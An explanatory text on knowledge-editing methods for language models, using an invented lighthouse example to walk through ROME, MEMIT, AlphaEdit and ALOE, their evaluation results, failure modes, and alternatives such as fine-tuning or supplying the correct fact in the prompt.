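Suppose old records confirm that Airey designed the Skerrin lighthouse, but a trained model still answers Moss. Retraining the whole model to fix one name would cost far too much. Researchers have instead developed knowledge editing, a group of methods that calculate a change to the weights intended to change the model's answer about one fact and leave its other answers alone. A developer can use these methods without knowing where the model stores the link to Moss, since Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts, barely predicts where an edit will work.

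### How researchers test an edit

The easiest test is whether the model gives the new answer to the exact question that the developer used for the edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adds three more, using an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball. The model should also answer "baseball" when someone rewords the question, still answer "basketball" for Magic Johnson, and write normal sentences instead of repeating "baseball" over and over. Research papers usually call the four tests efficacy, generalisation, specificity (or locality) and fluency.

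A model that passes all four can still be inconsistent, because one fact implies others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces six tests for these implied facts and applies them to about 5,000 edits. The table adapts the tests to the lighthouse.

| Test | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical implications | A list of Airey's works includes the Skerrin lighthouse |
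| Facts about the new answer | The birthplace of the lighthouse's designer is Airey's birthplace, not Moss's |
| Facts about other subjects | The designer of the lighthouse where Pell worked is Airey |
| Other names | "Skerrin Light" has the same designer |
| Other answers to the same question | Adding one keeper to the list does not remove the others |
| Other relations | The keeper in 1902 is still Pell |

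### ROME, the smallest change that stores one new link

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published together with causal tracing. It changes one weight matrix, W, the second of the two in a feed-forward layer. In the earlier lookup table, each unit in the layer had its own key, but in ROME a key is the list of all the units' activations at one token. The key for Skerrin comes from the last token of the lighthouse's name. Multiplying this key by W gives a value, which the layer adds to the hidden state.

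Before changing any weights, the program calculates a key, k\*, and a new value, v\*. It gets k\* by placing the name after 50 short random texts and averaging the activations. For v\*, it searches for a layer output that would make "Airey" as probable as possible. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Skerrin lighthouse is a", so that the model still treats Skerrin as a lighthouse.

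The last step is to find a change Δ to the matrix so that (W + Δ)k\* = v\*. If r = v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the current output, this means

Δk\* = r

Many different changes satisfy this equation. ROME picks the one that disturbs other subjects least. For any other key k, the output changes by Δk, so the program minimises the total

|Δk₁|² + |Δk₂|² + |Δk₃|² + …

over a large sample of keys from ordinary text, where |…|² adds up the squares of the numbers in a list. Let C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + k₃k₃ᵀ + … At the minimum, ΔC must equal a k\*ᵀ for some list of numbers a, because otherwise a further change that leaves Δk\* alone could reduce the total. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives Δ = a k\*ᵀC⁻¹, and the requirement Δk\* = r then fixes a. The result is

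new W = W + r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. The derivation assumes that W was already the best fit to the old keys and values, which is only roughly true of a trained model.

In an invented example, three lighthouses have keys of only two numbers each, and C is calculated from those keys. The edit should move Skerrin's output one unit from Moss to Airey. The table shows how far each lighthouse's output moves in that direction, with and without C in the formula.

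| Lighthouse | Key | Shift without C | Shift under ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skerrin | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Varness | (0.2, 0.98) | 0.2 | −0.21 |
| Torvay | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.26 |

Without C, the leak to another lighthouse equals the similarity of its key to Skerrin's, as in an ordinary gradient update. With C, the sum of the squared leaks falls from 0.40 to 0.11. It can't fall to zero, because in two dimensions no direction is at right angles to the keys of both Varness and Torvay. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves many more directions to choose from, but a real layer also has far more subjects to protect.

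Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false facts, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives percentages for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of figures show how often the new answer was more probable than the old one after an edit. The last column shows how often the right answer was still more probable than the new one for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

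| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Changing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. After the edit about Pierre Curie, the model described him as a physician in several contexts and still described Robert Millikan as a physicist. Two other editing methods also changed Millikan's field to medicine. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

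These edits replaced true facts with false ones, whereas a developer would want to do the opposite. The same formula can do both, and Meng and colleagues warn that people could use it to insert misinformation. A ROME edit changes the association only from subject to object. After the edit, the model may name Airey when asked who designed the lighthouse but not name the lighthouse when asked what Airey designed. Correcting the second answer would take another edit.

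### Many facts at once

ROME stores one fact at a time and stores it exactly. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference in its successor, MEMIT, is that the new facts only have to fit as well as possible, in the least-squares sense. This makes it possible to calculate thousands of edits together:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the new keys side by side, R contains the gap r for each, and C₀ is C multiplied by a number that sets how much the old associations count. In the lighthouse example, an edit that gave old and new associations equal weight would move Skerrin's output only 47 percent of the way to Airey, so Moss would still be slightly ahead. Giving the old associations a tenth of the weight would move it 90 percent of the way but would disturb the other lighthouses more.

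MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It edits them in order, and each layer supplies an equal share of the change still needed, so no single matrix has to change much.

In their main test of scale, Meng and colleagues added 10,000 true facts to GPT-J. The model edited with MEMIT correctly answered 96.7 percent of the questions about those facts and 89.7 percent of the reworded ones. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. With ROME, which had to make the same edits one after another, the model correctly answered 21.0 percent of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 percent.

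Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, add a stricter form of protection. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions in which those keys have almost no strength. Multiplying an edit by a projection matrix P removes every part of it that lies outside these directions. The protected keys then produce the same values as before:

(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

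This works only if the layer has unused directions. The three lighthouse keys use both dimensions, so AlphaEdit could not change Skerrin at all. Real layers have no completely unused directions either, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if the keys' strength in it falls below a small cutoff. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

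After 2,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 98.9 percent on the edited questions and 94.2 percent on reworded ones. With MEMIT, it scored about 65 percent on both. Both methods lowered the model's score on questions about similar subjects, from 89.5 percent before editing to 67.9 percent with AlphaEdit and 51.6 percent with MEMIT.

### Lower scores in realistic tests

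Most of these high scores come from tests that are easier than answering a user. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the usual testing program gives the model parts of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "Airey", which consists of the tokens "Ai" and "rey", and the edited model would start its answer with "Mo". The program marks that token wrong, but then inserts "Ai" before the model predicts the next token. The model easily predicts "rey" and earns half the marks for an answer it would not have given. The program also cuts the output to the length of the right answer, so "Airey, or rather Moss" would count as correct.

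Yang and colleagues instead let the model write until it stopped by itself and had another language model judge the answer. They used questions from ordinary question-answering datasets that the model had answered incorrectly before editing, and made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, reworded question |
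|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 56.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 56.0 | 57.6 |

The study's headline figure is lower still, an average success rate of 38.5 percent compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports. It covers six methods on an older Llama model, including two that store edits in added memory and often continued a correct answer with false information. One of those two scored 1.2 percent. On the same model, ROME scored 58.5 percent and fine-tuning 61.1 percent, so the average understates how well the better methods work. Even so, an edit that fixes the answer to one wording of a question has a roughly even chance of fixing the answer to another wording.

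A developer with one error to correct can test the edited model and try again if the edit fails. But when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, the average success rate fell to about 10 percent.

### Missing consequences

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the chosen fact well enough but did badly on most of the tests for consequences. A model edited to name Airey as the lighthouse's designer could therefore still give Moss's birthplace when asked where the designer was born.

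This may matter less for an isolated error. Cohen and colleagues count how many other facts an edit should change and call that number the edit's severity. An edit that moved Rome from Italy to France would affect the location of the Colosseum, the language people speak in the city and much else. Few facts depend on who designed an obscure lighthouse. They also found that edits to frequently mentioned subjects produced more logical errors, and that larger models handled the consequences of edits better. A wrong answer about Skerrin in a large model is therefore one of the easier cases to correct.

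### Damage to other answers

Repeated editing gradually harms facts that nobody meant to change. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as MEMIT made up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time, its score on similar subjects declined steadily. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

A single ROME edit can also ruin a model. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose about fiftyfold. The formula divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, so a very small divisor produces an enormous change. Here the divisor was about a thousand times below its normal range, and the size of the update was about a thousand times above its own. Such failures tend to happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. A developer can detect them by measuring the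 size of the update or by checking the model's perplexity before releasing it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, argue that the gradual damage comes from the way existing methods add up edits, and is avoidable. In their tests on Llama 3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits in sequence, while a single batch of 10,000 edits still worked. They derived a sequential method that gives exactly the same weights as one large batch. It keeps two running totals:

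A = (old keys' contribution) + sum of k kᵀ over all edits

B = sum of r kᵀ over all edits

with each gap r measured against the original weights W₀. After every new edit, the correct matrix is W₀ + B A⁻¹. (The full version also weights old and new facts.) Liu and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the total change to the weights then stays constant, however many edits the developer makes. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the limit grows in proportion to their number.

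The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding errors can build up in practice. It also shows only that sequential editing matches batch editing, so any weakness of batch editing remains. A developer who has kept the original weights and a list of corrections could get the same benefit by recalculating the whole batch whenever a correction is added.

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) tackles the leak between similar subjects by giving each edit an address, a list of numbers that the layer compares with its input. The edit takes effect only if the match exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 in the lighthouse example, the correction applies to Skerrin, which matches its own address at 1, but not to Torvay, which matches Skerrin's address at 0.6.

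Li and colleagues made between 839 and 1,301 edits to each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models gave the new answer for 95.5 to 99.9 percent of the edited questions, and at least 98.1 percent of answers outside the edits' scope stayed the same. But when the questions were reworded, the models gave the new answer only 21.7 to 47.2 percent of the time. Rewording a question changes the hidden state, which usually brings the match below the threshold. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gate opened to an average of 0.86 for original questions and 0.06 for reworded ones.

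AlphaEdit had the opposite problem on one of the models, Llama 3.1. The edited model gave the new answer to at least 80 percent of reworded questions, but only 33 to 58 percent of the answers that should have stayed the same did so. ALOE is therefore good at leaving other facts intact, but at present this is partly because it fails to correct the fact when users phrase the question differently.

### Whether the old answer is still there

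An edited model may still contain the association that the edit was supposed to replace. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for the old association in *One Mask to Rule Them All* by setting some of the weights in the edited matrix to zero. In one of their examples, an edit makes the model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. If the model answers "radium" again with those weights at zero, the edit must have left it able to produce the original answer.

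The researchers trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in the matrix. A zero removes the weight. They trained the mask to make the original answers more probable than the edited ones, while removing few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original. They used the same mask for thousands of edits, each with its own edited matrix, and then tested it on edits not used in training. The table gives percentages.

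| Model and method | Weights removed | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Original top answer back, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0 | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama 3.2, ROME | 10.0 | 90 | 79 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5, ROME | 15.3 | 87 | 68 | 66 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5 | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2, MEMIT | 8.8 | 87 | 78 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 7.9 | 88 | 70 | 60 |

"Reversed" means only that the original answer became more probable than the edited one. The last column is stricter, since it requires the model's most likely next token to be the same as before the edit.

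A mask can't contain the answers to questions it wasn't trained on, so most of these answers must have survived somewhere in the model. The training and test edits used the same ten relations, so the mask could have learned to favour typical answers, but on ten new relations it still reversed 77 percent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama 3.2. It is perhaps not very surprising that the old facts survive, since ROME changes only one matrix and several parts of a network can contribute to an answer.

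Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' success to their strength. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit adds a signal about 35 times larger than normal at the edited layer. Attention heads in later layers then concentrate on this signal and pass on little of the original information. The edited answers had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing. The mask removed most of the excess attention to the edit's signal. When it was applied during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. The researchers conclude that edits need this mechanism, but 38 percent still succeeded with the mask, which suggests that some do not.

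When Benz and colleagues edited Elon Musk's birthplace in a model, the new answer emerged 15 layers earlier than the original had, which fits this account. They argue that a real update to the model's knowledge would have appeared at a depth similar to the original's. This is a single example, although editing a much earlier layer gave a similar result.

For the Skerrin lighthouse, these findings suggest that an edit could make the model output Airey while its other layers still promote Moss. Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work in which edited models returned to their original answers under adversarial prompts. They also think suppression explains the missing consequences, since a question that doesn't trigger the strong signal would draw on the old association. However, their experiment edited true facts that the model had learned in pretraining, perhaps from many documents. A false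 association from a few pages probably has less support elsewhere in the network, and no one has tested whether it would come back as easily. The researchers also did not test AlphaEdit.

An edit meant to correct a fact may itself turn out to be wrong and need undoing. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to undo chosen edits and keep the rest, using only the edited model. In one test on GPT-2 XL with ROME, 74 percent of the model's answers on the edits meant to be kept still matched those of the edited model, compared with 21 percent for a cruder method that removes all the strongest components of the edited matrix. The approach depends on edits being concentrated in those components, so it is not a way to remove a falsehood that the model learned in ordinary training. The researchers claim success only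 for a moderate number of edits.

### Alternatives to editing

A developer could fine-tune the model on a few sentences that name Airey. In the realistic tests, this did about as well as ROME on reworded questions. Its main weakness is that it damages the model's answers about similar subjects. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with GPT-J, the model still favoured the right answer for only 10.3 percent of similar subjects after fine-tuning one layer, compared with 78.9 percent after ROME. Penalising changes in the model's other predictions should help, since Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting this way. Fine-tuning may also repair less than it seems to. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, corrective training restored the true capitals in direct comparisons but not in the guessing game.

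Removing the false text and training again is the only remedy that prevents the model from learning the false association at all. It requires finding every retelling of the story about Moss, and retraining is too expensive to justify for one error. It also doesn't teach the model the right answer. If the three pages that name Airey are too few for the model to learn from, its answer will be a guess, which might even be Moss. The cheaper version is to correct the data now for the next model's training, ideally adding several differently worded pages that name Airey.

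Unlearning tries to make a finished model behave as if it had never learned something, usually through further training. Jiang and colleagues point out that this differs from reversing an edit, which must also restore an earlier answer. If the model unlearned Moss as Skerrin's designer, it might guess another name. Unlearning makes more sense when a developer knows that a claim is false but doesn't know the truth. For example, a developer might learn from records that Rudd was never a lighthouse keeper but not find out who was, and so have no new answer to insert.

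The last alternative is to put the right fact in the prompt without changing the weights. When someone asks about the Skerrin lighthouse, the product's software adds a sentence to the prompt saying that Airey designed it. This method did better on Cohen and colleagues' tests of consequences than any of the methods that changed weights, though it still left considerable room for improvement. A model that reads Airey's name can then use what it has learned about him, just as Tian and Rizoiu's models used the name of a false capital once they had written it down.

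The software has to recognise which questions need the added sentence, including ones that mention the lighthouse only indirectly. The correction also disappears when someone runs the model without that software, which anyone who downloads open weights can do.

For a single known error in a chatbot that the developer runs, supplying the right fact at question time is the best choice. This uses a few extra tokens and doesn't affect answers about other subjects, and the developer can withdraw the correction immediately if it turns out to be wrong. If the developer has to release the weights, one ROME edit on a saved copy of the model is a reasonable second choice. Before releasing the edited model, the developer should have it write full answers to many wordings of the question, and check its answers about Pell, other lighthouses and Airey himself.
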